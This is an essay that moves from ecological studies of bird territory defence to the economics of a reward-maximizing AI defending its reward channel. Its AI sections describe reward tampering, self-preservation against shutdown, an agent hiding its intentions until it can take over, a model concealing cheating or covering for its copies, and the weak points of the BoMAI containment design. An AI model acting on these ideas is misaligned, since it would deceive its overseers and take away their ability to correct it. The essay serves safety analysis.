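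Eberhard and Ewald explain the change in territory size by the empty ground around the flowers. An owner with few intruders can meet each one before it reaches the nectar, which saves more when the patch is richer. With many intruders, a long chase leaves the flowers open to the others, so the owner defends only the patch itself. Nearly all of the change in territory size was in this outer zone, which was in effect a safety margin that the birds reduced when it was no longer worth defending.

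Territory size is therefore only a rough measure of how much an animal defends. Rousseu and colleagues point out that few hummingbird studies have measured how exclusively owners use their food. An owner that retreats to its flowers may chase intruders harder than before and still lose more nectar.

### Flycatchers with time to spare

Prescott and Middleton tested the time-minimizer predictions on willow flycatchers, small insect-eating birds, near Guelph, Ontario. The species seemed ideal because 13 of 14 females laid four eggs in their first clutch, even though the average food supply varied fourfold between territories. Males also spent 62.6% of their time sitting and only 4.9% foraging.

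Prescott and Middleton observed 15 territories 61 times in total during 1984 and 1985. They trapped insects to estimate the food supply, counted neighbouring males, and estimated how much other species competed for the same insects. The model predicted how each of these three factors would change territory size, feeding time and defence time. They tested all nine predictions in each of three breeding stages and over the whole season, which made 36 tests. Five results matched the predictions, but about two would be expected to match by chance at the 5% significance level they used, and the five formed no consistent pattern.

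Defence seems to have taken these birds very little effort. They defended mainly by singing, which took up 24% of a male's time, while chases took 0.3%. A flycatcher can also watch for insects while it advertises its territory. Males with larger territories spent no more time on defence and no less time sitting. If extra land takes almost no extra effort to defend, an owner has little reason to give it up, even when it already has enough food.

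Prescott and Middleton think the surplus protects the birds against sudden changes in food or competition. Insect numbers depend on the weather, and a bird with spare land and time can get through a bad spell without fighting for more. An experiment on rufous-sided towhees supports this, since the birds enlarged their territories only after their insect supply had fallen by more than 30%. Myers and colleagues offer a similar explanation for sanderlings, which often hold far more food than they need on beaches where a storm can rearrange the prey.

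The insurance explanation doesn't support the original model, which doesn't account for bad days. It could also explain almost any surplus unless researchers work out how large a reserve the animal should keep. Eberhard and Ewald make it somewhat easier to test by predicting that owners should insure less when their food supply is rich and stable. Prescott and Middleton expect the flycatchers to match the time-minimizer model more closely in years when insects are scarce or competitors are numerous, but they did not observe such a year.

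They also found that average territory size grew from about 2,200 square metres, when males first settled, to 4,100, when they had young to feed. Over the whole season, territory size correlated with the energy needs of all the birds living there. Hixon designed his model for animals that weren't breeding. A flycatcher's need may be fixed on any given day, but it increases when the eggs hatch.

### Finding out what an animal maximizes

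Each of these tests assumes a goal for the animal, but Graham Pyke tested several possible goals in *The Economics of Territory Size and Time Budget in the Golden-Winged Sunbird* (1979). He calculated the territory size and daily routine that would best serve each of four goals, then compared the results with Gill and Wolf's field records. The goals included maximizing net energy gain and minimizing energy use while still meeting the day's needs. Minimizing energy use gave the closest match.

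The amount of defence a model predicts depends heavily on the goal it assumes. At the rates in the sunbird's energy budget, a bird trying to use as little energy as possible should spend at most 14 minutes on defence to save an hour of foraging. A bird with the same fixed need and the same rivals that is trying to sit for as long as possible could spend about 43 minutes, or three times as long. That figure allows for the extra foraging needed to replace the energy burned in defence, and assumes 3 microlitres of nectar per flower.

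One of the four candidates was bound to fit best, and matching existing records is weaker evidence than correctly predicting new ones. Arnold recommends the more direct approach of recording energy gain, foraging time and lifetime number of offspring for many individuals. Researchers could then see whether energy gain or foraging time is linked to having more offspring.

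## Why a reward-maximizing AI would protect its reward channel, and what it would pay with

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an idealized AI agent defined to maximize its reward over a fixed number of future steps. The agent is based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and could not run on any real computer. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to change its own inputs. To maximize its reward, the agent programs the box to output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

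The agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box, and $\bar r$ the average reward per step it expects without using it. If the agent tries the box, it can expect at least $P$ per step, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it doesn't try, it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes full reward when there is no box. The agent is therefore sure to use the box once

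$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent's decision to switch depends on how much reward it expects from its ordinary task. An agent that expects 0.5 per step switches by the time it is 67% confident, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time it is 91% confident.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In the case they analyse, the environment can replace the agent with a "simpleton" program that gets no reward. The box supplies full reward for as long as the original code runs, so the agent maximizes reward by keeping that code intact and behaves exactly like an agent built only to survive. They argue that this carries over to more realistic agents, but they show it only for this special case. They also suggest that an agent could make itself safe enough to use the box by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

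This explains why a reward maximizer would protect its reward channel, but the model doesn't show how much it would give up to do so, because using the box requires no sacrifice. Each action has one part for the box and another for the outside world, so programming the box takes no time away from anything else. Nothing in the outside world can read the box's program, so tampering doesn't alarm anyone. Once reward is at its maximum, the agent has nothing better to do than survive. A sunbird that was always full and never tired would similarly lose nothing by chasing rivals all day.

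### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to analyse tampering. Arrows in these diagrams show how an agent's decisions affect the world and how the world affects its reward. An agent has a reason to influence something only if it can and doing so raises the reward it observes, so that thing must lie on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. The diagram alone doesn't show whether tampering along such a path is worthwhile.

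Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, determine whether each object in the area earns the agent +1 or −1 per step. The designers want diamonds, but the settings mistakenly start out rewarding rocks instead. A user standing in the grid corrects them if the agent walks past. The grid also has two special tiles, one that flips the rock setting when the agent steps on it and one that flips the diamond setting.

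Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. After the user's correction, the agent can earn 1 point per step. If it avoids the user and gathers rocks, it earns 2. If it also steps on the diamond tile, rocks and diamonds both count as +1, and it can earn 3. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the optimal standard agent makes the reward for both objects positive and collects them all.

That conclusion holds only if the episode is long enough. Suppose the trip to the tile and the extra pushing delay the agent's reward by 4 steps. Gathering only rocks earns 2 points per step for $n$ steps, while tampering earns 3 points per step for $n-4$ steps, which is more only if $n$ is above 12. In a shorter episode, the agent should leave the tile alone because it would lose more reward during the delay than it would gain afterward.

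Everitt and colleagues also describe a design, first proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, that removes the reason to step on the tile. A standard agent values each future state by the reward function that will apply at that time. The redesigned agent values every future state by the function that applies now. If $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $\Theta_t$ the settings at that step, and $k$ the step at which the agent decides, its objective changes from

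$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \quad \text{to} \quad \sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

The initial settings penalize the agent for a diamond in the goal area. That penalty still applies in an imagined future where the tile has changed the settings, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the tile.

This agent may still defend its settings. If it foresees that a correction would make it push the rocks back out, it has a reason to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. To remove this second incentive, Everitt and colleagues have the agent plan as if its present reward function would guide all its later choices, even if someone changes the function. It then gathers diamonds, without avoiding the user or stepping on the tiles. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. The result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions.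 If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the idea of judging plans by the current reward function into a practical learning algorithm.

Neither version stops an agent from feeding the reward function false information. In another grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens, and the current reward function counts them as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues credit the researcher Bill Hibbard with one remedy, which is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its camera images. An agent that has taped up a picture knows there is no diamond behind it. But the reward function would have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which may be hard.

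Designers could instead try to keep the reward channel out of the agent's reach. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recommends designing systems so that agents cannot gain control of their reward signals, because a better description of the task doesn't help once an agent controls the measurement. Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will keep working as agents become more capable, so they prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

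### Six assumptions and a missing price

Michael Cohen illustrates his and his colleagues' argument about an agent's inputs with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen: reward depends on the number on the box, or it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will learn that maximizing reward means controlling what the camera sees.

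Cohen and colleagues need six assumptions to get from this ambiguity to an agent that takes over the world. Cohen defends each of them in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and plans rationally under uncertainty. It will run a test if the answer is worth more than the test costs.
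3. It has no strong built-in bias against the camera hypothesis. A chess program might have one, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply. This may fail if the agent has a short horizon, because a test then takes up more of the time it cares about.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This includes taking lasting control of its own reward.
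6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the less capable side is humanity.

In the essay, Cohen estimates how likely each assumption is to fail, deliberately leaning towards optimism. Cohen rates rational planning as the weakest assumption, with a 40% chance that it fails for at least 40% of the most advanced agents built by people who make no effort to avoid the problem. But Cohen gives only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one assumption. These are one researcher's judgements, and other researchers doubt that systems trained with reward would pursue reward at all.

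If all six assumptions hold, the agent takes control, but this doesn't determine how much energy it then puts into keeping control. The fifth assumption implies that the agent can probably find some way to reduce whatever risk remains, but it may have better things to do. The second and fourth assumptions cover the costs of learning and experiments, but not the cost of building defenses.

The claim about amount depends on a premise outside the list, that using energy doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Cohen states this premise in the interview. When the host suggests a trade-off between protection and the resources it uses, Cohen replies that "we have some intuitive sense that when we spend energy that's bad", but that it is unclear how anyone would build this into an agent. The agent picks actions that maximize reward, so if it can raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million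 years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$, it will.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) restates the argument, but it isn't independent support because Cohen co-wrote it. It compares the agent to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once it is a full-grown grizzly, can take the fish from the trainer's hands. Similarly, an AI system that understands its own training could conclude that all its past successes put a high number in a certain memory location, and that it could write the number there itself. Citing the 2022 paper, Bengio and colleagues call tampering the optimal policy for long-term reward "under mild assumptions", but judging by Cohen's own odds, some of those assumptions could well fail.

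The takeover argument depends more than the fortress argument does on what happens if people notice. An agent that tampered openly would risk being switched off, so it would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. In the meantime, it might pursue its ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion. After the takeover, it would want enough control over society to guarantee electricity and spare parts. That doesn't require ever more control, so the argument doesn't by itself show that the agent would keep building defences.

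### A territory made of reward

Most terms in the ecological model have a counterpart for a reward maximizer.

| Term | Sunbird | Reward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Resource | Nectar in a patch of flowers | Future reward through the channel |
| Intruders | Other nectar feeders | People who might correct the channel or switch it off, and rival AI systems |
| Loss without defence | A larger share of the nectar | A higher chance per step of losing the channel |
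| Means of defence | Chases and displays | Concealment, backups, guarded hardware, control over people |
| Cost of defence | Energy, time, risk of injury | Delay, reward forgone, risk of provoking a loss |
| Alternatives | Sitting, or feeding elsewhere | Doing the task, or accepting a correction |

The comparison with sunbirds is inexact. A sunbird that loses some nectar can feed from other flowers while the drained ones refill. An agent that loses its reward channel may lose all its future reward at once, so a small risk can matter more to it than a small theft does to a bird. Some threats, such as a comet or a power failure, involve no opponent who could be provoked by the agent's defences. But the people who might cut off the reward may also be the ones who supply it.

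The largest difference is that a sunbird both uses and gains calories by defending its nectar, so the energy it uses reduces the energy it gains. A bird that put unlimited energy into defence would starve, even if it lost no more nectar.

A reward maximizer may use electricity, steel or computer chips to defend its reward channel, but it values these only for the reward they can bring. If it has more electricity than it can use to earn reward, it loses no reward by putting the surplus into defence. People would still lose energy they might want for growing food, but the agent would count this loss only if they responded in a way that affected its reward. Similarly, Brown left a neighbour's losses out of the economics of a territory unless the neighbour retaliated.

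When an agent uses energy to protect its reward channel, it gives up any reward it could have earned by using that energy another way. For example, if a coding system has a fixed amount of computing time for a set of exercises, hiding an edit to the tests leaves it less time to solve the exercises. Even an agent that doesn't care how much energy it uses may have to wait while it builds a power station, and people may notice the construction.

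### When another layer of protection is worth it

The agent's real costs are therefore delay, reward forgone and the risk of provoking a loss. Let $V$ be the reward it expects in future if it keeps the channel. Suppose that one more layer of protection lowers the chance of loss by $\Delta p$, costs $c$ in delayed or forgone reward, and adds a chance $q$ of provoking the loss it is meant to prevent. If these risks are small, the layer is worth adding only when

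$$\Delta p \cdot V > c + q \cdot V.$$

Cohen's example leaves out both costs on the right, so any reduction in risk is worth having, however small.

Cohen's numbers show how much it matters if an agent must give up even a little reward to lower its risk. Suppose a loss would forfeit a million years of maximal reward, and every year counts equally. Lowering the risk from one in a million to one in ten million then saves about 329 days of reward on average. The next tenfold reduction saves 33 days, the one after that 3.3 days, and the fourth 8 hours. If each reduction requires giving up a day of reward, the agent makes three of them and stops with a one-in-a-billion chance of loss. If the future at stake were ten times longer, it would make one more.

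A risk of provocation works differently, because the size of the future doesn't matter. If each layer of protection has a one-in-a-billion chance of provoking a loss, the agent again stops after three layers, since the fourth would remove slightly less risk than it adds. Multiplying the future's value $V$ by a million wouldn't change this, because the expected benefit of each layer and the expected loss from provocation would grow by the same factor.

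These stopping points exist because each new layer costs the same but brings less benefit. If the agent could keep finding layers whose costs fell as fast as their benefits, it might go on adding protection indefinitely. The "always more" claim therefore requires costs to be negligible, though not necessarily zero, compared with the risk each new layer removes.

In a recent experiment, a small penalty made a large difference to tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained simple agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned up to 1 point for finishing, plus some reward for relieving artificial "needs" that built up over time. When they also had an action that reset the needs directly, only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In further runs, Metoyer deducted 0.1 points of reward for each reset, and every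 run learned the task. With a deduction of 0.01 points, only 3 of 20 runs did.

The charge worked because Metoyer subtracted it from the reward that the agents were trained on. A charge in electricity would have had no effect, since electricity played no part in their reward. Metoyer also calculated the best policy for a smaller grid, which stopped using the reset once the charge rose above 0.011 or 0.035 points, depending on how quickly the needs grew. Even with no charge, the best policy used the reset only once or twice and still reached the goal. The trained agents did much worse, so a real system may tamper far more than is good for its own reward. Nobody tried to take the reset away from the agents, so the experiment tests the effect of charging for tampering but doesn't test what agents would give up to defend the reset.

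An agent probably has the most to lose from protecting its reward channel before it has secure control. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says that people would shut down an agent that merely rewrote its own reward, so this would be a poor way to get maximal reward forever. Any visible defence has the same problem. Such an agent might therefore do very little to protect the channel, or nothing that anyone would notice, even if it would fortify it heavily as soon as it could do so safely.

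After a successful takeover, all three costs could become very small. The agent would already receive the maximum reward at every step, so it would gain nothing by using its resources elsewhere. A separate helper program, of the kind Cohen describes in the essay, could do the building without interrupting the reward, and nobody would be left to provoke. Cohen's fortress is most plausible in this case, but the agent's own projects could still go wrong. Cohen points out in the interview that an agent almost certain of its future reward would become wary of doing things nobody has done before, such as taking apart the computer it runs on. A comet shield could carry the same kind of risk. If building the shield were more likely than a comet to damage the reward channel, the agent would do better not to build it, however much spare energy it had.

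## How discounting and horizon set the amount worth spending

A small model can show how much an agent would spend on defending its reward channel at different discount factors and horizons. The model and its figures are invented for illustration.

Suppose an agent spends a share $x$ of each time step on defence and the rest on its task, which earns it $1-x$ points. At the end of each step there is some chance that it loses the channel and never earns anything again. This chance is the hazard, which is 1% per step without defence and falls as the agent spends more:

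$$h(x) = 0.01\,e^{-10x}.$$

Spending 10% of each step on defence cuts the hazard to 0.37%, and every further 7% of the step halves it.

While the agent still has the channel, it faces the same future at every step, so the best share is also the same at every step. Let $V$ be the discounted reward it expects from now on. It earns $1-x$ now, keeps the channel with probability $1-h(x)$, and then expects $V$ again one step later. So $V = (1-x) + \gamma(1-h(x))V$, which gives

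$$V = \frac{1-x}{1-\gamma(1-h(x))}.$$

If the agent raises $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ for one step, it loses $\delta$ points immediately. The hazard falls by about $10h\delta$, and losing the channel would forfeit $\gamma V$, so the agent gains about $10h\delta\gamma V$ on average. The best share is where gain and loss are equal, at $10\gamma hV = 1$. Substituting the formula for $V$ gives

$$\gamma\,h(x)\,(9-10x) = 1-\gamma.$$

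The left side falls steadily as $x$ rises, so there is at most one solution. If the left side is too small at $x = 0$, the agent does best without any defence.

| Discount factor γ | Best share spent on defence | Hazard per step that remains | Expected total without defence | Expected total with the best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 1% | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 19% | 0.14% | 50 | 71 |
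| 0.999 | 39% | 0.020% | 91 | 507 |
| 0.9999 | 58% | 0.0031% | 99 | 3,224 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 90% | 0.00012% | 100 | 81,031 |

The undiscounted agent earns only a tenth of a point per step, but it expects to keep the channel for about 810,000 steps instead of 100. Even this agent limits the time it spends on defence, because that time earns nothing and guarding a channel that delivered no reward would be pointless.

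The 90% figure comes from the 10 in the exponent, which sets how effective defence is. With $k$ in place of 10, an undiscounted agent spends a share $1-1/k$ of its time on defence, whatever the size of the original danger. That is half its time at $k=2$ and 99% at $k=100$. An agent with γ = 0.99 spends nothing at $k=2$, because defence works too poorly to be worthwhile, and 19% at $k=10$. At $k=100$ it spends only 4.5%, because a little defence removes nearly all the danger. More effective defence can therefore raise or lower the amount a discounting agent spends.

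### When no defence is worthwhile

At $x=0$ the condition becomes $0.09\gamma = 1-\gamma$, so the agent defends its channel only when γ is above about 0.917. By the usual rule of thumb, this is a horizon of about 12 steps. An agent with a lower γ accepts a 1% risk at every step of losing everything, because it discounts the future reward it might save too heavily.

The danger must also be large enough. If γ stays at 0.99 and the unprotected hazard is $h_0$ instead of 1%, defence is worthwhile only when

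$$h_0 > \frac{1-\gamma}{9\gamma} \approx 0.11\%.$$

At exactly that hazard, an undefended agent expects 90 points out of a possible 100. It could reduce the risk, but it would lose at least as much reward in the time this took as it saved. A nectar-feeding bird similarly ignores rivals when it has plenty of food. Such a bird also abandons a poor patch, but the model has no equivalent because its agent has nowhere else to go.

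An agent with another source of reward would spend less on defending the channel. Suppose it could still earn half a point per step after losing the channel. With γ = 0.99 and the original 1% hazard, the best share to spend on defense falls from 19% to 11%. If the agent could still earn more than about 0.8 points per step, it would not defend the channel at all.

Multiplying every reward by the same constant doesn't change how much protection is worth getting. If each step yields a billion times as much reward, the future is worth a billion times more, but so is the time the agent takes away from its task, and the two effects cancel. In the earlier example, where a tenfold stake led the agent to get twice as much protection, each unit of protection still required giving up 2 points. Large rewards make an agent more protective only if the reward it gives up for protection doesn't grow with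 them.

### Defence that uses up no reward

Now suppose that defence takes no time away from the task, and let $e$ be the amount of effort, measured so that one unit is what used to fill a whole step. The agent earns a full point at every step, and

$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-h(e))}.$$

More effort always lowers the hazard, and a lower hazard always raises $V$ as long as γ is above zero, so the agent always gains by spending more. This is true even for the agent with γ = 0.9, which spent nothing when defence took time from its task. One unit of effort brings its expected total within 0.00004 points of the ceiling of 10, but it would still gain slightly from another unit. Discounting shrinks the benefit of Cohen's ever-more-secure fortress but never to zero, so only a cost in reward can make the agent stop adding effort.

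Even a tiny penalty is enough to limit effort. If each unit of effort takes away a millionth of a point per step, the agent with γ = 0.99 stops at about 1.6 units, leaving a hazard of roughly one in a billion. Making the penalty a million times smaller increases the agent's effort only about eightfold.

That modest increase depends on the exponential formula, in which each extra unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the hazard is instead $0.01/(1+10e)$, it falls just as quickly at first but much more slowly later. At the original price, the agent with γ = 0.99 then spends about 15% of each step on defence. At a millionth of that price, it uses about 314 units, roughly 2,000 times as much. So how much defence a capable agent would build when the price is close to zero depends greatly on how hard the last small risks are to remove, which nobody has measured for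 a reward channel.

### What a finite horizon does

Now suppose an agent doesn't discount but counts reward only until the end of an episode. The same marginal rule applies, so it defends the channel only when the hazard multiplied by the remaining reward is more than a tenth of a point. With an unprotected hazard of 1%, the remaining reward must be more than 10 points.

The agent therefore spends no time on defence in the last 11 steps. The share of its time spent on defence starts at about 20% in a 100-step episode and about 41% in a 1,000-step episode, then falls to zero as the end approaches. A short enough episode removes the reason to defend the channel, but a long one may leave most of that reason in place.

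*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) presents Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), a design that combines a finite horizon with a physical barrier. BoMAI is "myopic" because it chooses actions only for the reward in its current episode. The design tries to prevent an agent from taking over its own reward. Cohen and Hutter later co-wrote the argument that an advanced agent would do this.

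BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator sits inside, reads the text it produces, and types in observations and a reward from 0 to 1 at each step. The operator can press a button to leave, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. A plan that works through the outside world therefore can't take effect in time to raise the reward BoMAI counts. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. BoMAI learns from these episodes, relies on the mentor less over time, and eventually gets at least as much reward as the mentor would.

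### What the sealed room has to assume

The design assumes that no information leaves the room during an episode. The appendices to an earlier version, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), propose a glass box for the operator, surrounded by layers of near-vacuum and concrete. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation.

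BoMAI's hypotheses must also include a true description of its surroundings, a requirement Cohen and colleagues call the Prior Support assumption. To meet it, BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, so nobody could actually run BoMAI. Cohen and colleagues hope that a practical system could one day use the same safety features.

The hardest part is making sure BoMAI learns that the outside world can't increase its reward. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) points out that an episode's rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone could still alter after the door opens. BoMAI might suspect that the stored number is the one that counts, and could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change it. The room's layout leaves no outside route to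 the reward as the operator gives it, but BoMAI plans with a world model it has learned, and that model may include such a route.

To prevent this, the design favours models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Because the room is sealed, an accurate model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. The Space Requirements assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model with a route through the outside world from BoMAI's actions to its reward must use more memory than the true model. If this holds, the designers can set the memory penalty high enough to make it as likely as they want that BoMAI eventually plans only with models that have no such route.

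There is little evidence for this assumption. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks and found that successful programs generally used larger neural networks for environments with more variables. Testing the assumption requires comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, and they found no data of that kind. They describe their evidence as preliminary.

The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that it would learn that an open door ends its reward well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They call this argument "hand-waving". They also consider whether BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening harm outside. The operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving, since BoMAI can act outside only through the operator.

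BoMAI can still reach part of its reward channel, because the operator, the keyboard and the exit button are in the room. It loses its remaining reward if the operator presses the button early, so it has a reason to prevent this. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power inside the box, and their proof covers only power outside it.

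### Reward within the episode or beyond it

BoMAI's designers wrote its horizon into its objective, but companies that train language models with reinforcement learning cannot do this directly. A model that comes to seek reward may count it over a longer or shorter span than the one used in training. In 2026, AI safety researchers debated which span was more likely. A *within-episode* reward seeker counts only the reward for its current episode, while a *beyond-episode* reward seeker also counts reward that it, or other copies of the same model, may receive later.

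The boundary of an episode is less obvious for a language model than for a game. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods, explains that an episode usually ends when the model outputs a marker that completes its response, so the model's behaviour determines its length. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward. By this definition, if a model completes a task and then receives a separate reward for admitting any cheating, the admission is a new episode. If several transcripts together determine one reward, they belong to the same episode.

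Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of its response. According to Redwood Research, the return on every action then equals the reward for the whole episode. Rewards are not discounted within the episode, so the model's horizon depends on where the episode ends.

Defence may also reduce reward less than it does in the time-budget model. An AI model that used part of a long response to protect its grader would lose reward only if its final answer got worse or the response became too long. Some training methods penalize length. The survey describes ThinkPrune, which gives no reward to any response over a set limit, and LCPO, which combines reward for correct answers with a penalty based on length. Developers use such methods to avoid rambling and wasted computation, but the methods would also reduce the reward of a model that spent time on defence.

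The main argument for within-episode reward seeking is that training doesn't reward a model for what happens in other episodes. *Non-myopia stories*, a review of arguments on the subject, treats this as the reason researchers typically expect models to care only about the current episode.

When episodes affect each other, a broader motive can lower a model's reward. Suppose a coding model cheats, and developers then reward it separately for an honest account of what it did. If it seeks only the reward for the account, it admits the cheating. If it also seeks later reward, it may hide the cheating so that nobody closes the loophole, and it then earns less for the account. Training would weaken the broader motive, unless the model understood this and behaved well to keep the motive. Redwood Research makes the related point that a model monitoring another copy of itself has no obvious reason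 to cover for the copy if it seeks only its own reward.

When episodes are isolated, this pressure disappears. A model that seeks reward across all episodes usually does best by earning as much as it can in each one, as a within-episode reward seeker does, so training does little to separate the two. A model may even start out seeking reward across all episodes, because the text it learned from usually refers to an AI model by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual.

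A short episode doesn't guarantee a short-term aim. *Two concepts of an episode* describes a company that rewards a model right away for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. If the company judges these actions well, a model that really pursues long-term profit may earn the most reward. Its goal would be profit rather than reward, but it would extend well beyond the episode.

Developers' choices about which models to release may also favour longer horizons. Redwood Research describes an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its own training inside an isolated computer. A within-episode reward seeker should accept and set its reward to the maximum, even if the developers then discard it, because it doesn't value reward after the episode. A model that aims to stay in use should decline. If developers keep discarding the models that accept,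 the remaining models may be well behaved, have longer-term aims, or simply not believe the offer. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that a competent model with a long-run goal will tend to act in ways that keep it in use, because staying in use serves the goal.

A model's goals might also become longer-term after release. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a copy with a long-term goal has reason to pass that goal to other copies through shared memory or messages. A copy that seeks only its present reward has no similar reason to preserve its goal, so the long-term goal might spread even if it started in a single copy. The essay describes its analysis as speculative.

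The arguments for within-episode reward seeking seem stronger where training episodes interact, because training then penalizes the alternative. There is much less reason to be confident where episodes are isolated. Existing measurements don't settle the matter. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewards, then compared the copies' behaviour. This can show whether a model follows the grader, but not whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal.

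*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up paper, says that current models probably seek approval for its own sake. To test whether a model instead seeks approval as a means to long-term goals, it suggests changing what the model believes about its graders' power over those goals. This test might not fully reveal the model's horizon, because a model that values approval for its own sake could still count the approval it will receive in later episodes.

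Even if within-episode reward seeking is the usual result, the length of the episode matters. Redwood Research thinks that a model rewarded after building one training environment would probably have too little time to take control from people, but that a model that treated its whole deployment as one episode might have enough. It also argues that a sufficiently capable system might take control even for a modest aim, because force could be more reliable than trusting people to deliver the reward.

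Whether an agent gains by taking control of its reward depends on how reliably people already deliver it. Suppose they deliver the maximum reward 99.9% of the time, and a failed attempt to take control would forfeit it. An attempt with more than a 0.1% chance of failure would then lower the agent's expected reward, even if it took no effort.

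## Bounded and unbounded objectives compared

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a very modest goal could lead an AI system to use enormous resources. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of his book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of an agent that wants ten paperclips and nothing else. Even when the tenth seems to be finished, the agent can never be completely sure of its count, and it always prefers a little more certainty to doing nothing. So it keeps checking, and may build more and more equipment to check with.

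This goal is bounded, because an eleventh paperclip adds nothing. Suppose having ten is worth 1 to the agent, and each recount finds and fixes nine out of ten remaining mistakes. A recount that raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% then adds 0.0009. If making a recount also lowers the total value by 0.00001, that one is worthwhile, and so is the next, which adds 0.00009. A third would add only 0.000009, so the agent stops and accepts a one-in-100,000 chance of being wrong. Any fixed loss per recount eventually stops the agent, because all possible recounts together can't add more than the 0.001 that was missing at the start. With a loss of 0.00001 each, the agent would never make more than 100 recounts, however slowly the chance of error fell.

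An agent that wants only ten paperclips may lose nothing by recounting them, because once they exist it has no other use for electricity or steel. It would stop only if another recount might do more harm than good, for example by breaking a paperclip or alarming people who could switch the agent off.

A ceiling also does surprisingly little before the agent reaches it. In the time-budget model, an agent splits each step between its task and defence, and an undefended step carries a 1% chance of losing the reward channel. Suppose that the agent wants ten points in total and doesn't mind how long they take. If it spends a share $x$ of each step on defence, it needs $10/(1-x)$ steps, and its risk of losing the channel before it finishes is roughly

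$$\frac{10\,h(x)}{1-x}.$$

The risk of losing the channel before finishing is smallest at $x = 0.9$, when the agent spends 90% of its time on defence. It then takes 100 steps to finish and the risk is about 0.012%, compared with 10 steps and about 10% without defence. The undiscounted maximizer spent the same share of its time on defence, and an agent that wanted a million points would too, so the ceiling limits how long the agent defends its channel but not the share of its time it spends doing so.

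### A fixed need in every step

Many needs recur, such as a sunbird's daily need for nectar. Suppose that half a point per step satisfies the agent completely, and that it discounts future steps as before. It can earn half a point in half a step. If it has no other use for the remaining half, it loses nothing by spending all of it on defence.

The bounded agent, which needs a fixed amount of reward per step, spends 50% of its time defending its reward channel at discount factors (γ) of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. The unbounded agent, which always wants more reward, spends 0%, 19% and 39%. The bounded agent defends more in each case because it can do so without giving up any reward it wants. Above a discount factor of about 0.9997, the two agents spend the same share of their time on defence. At γ = 0.9999, for instance, both spend 58%, and the bounded agent accepts slightly less reward than it needs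 at every step to protect its future reward.

Now suppose the spare time is worth something to the agent. Count a fully satisfied step as 1, and let a full step of defence cost $c$. As long as the agent still meets its need, its expected total is

$$V = \frac{1-cx}{1-\gamma(1-h(x))},$$

and the best share satisfies

$$\gamma\,h(x)\left(\frac{10}{c}-1-10x\right)=1-\gamma,$$

unless this would take more than the spare half-step, in which case the agent stops at 50%.

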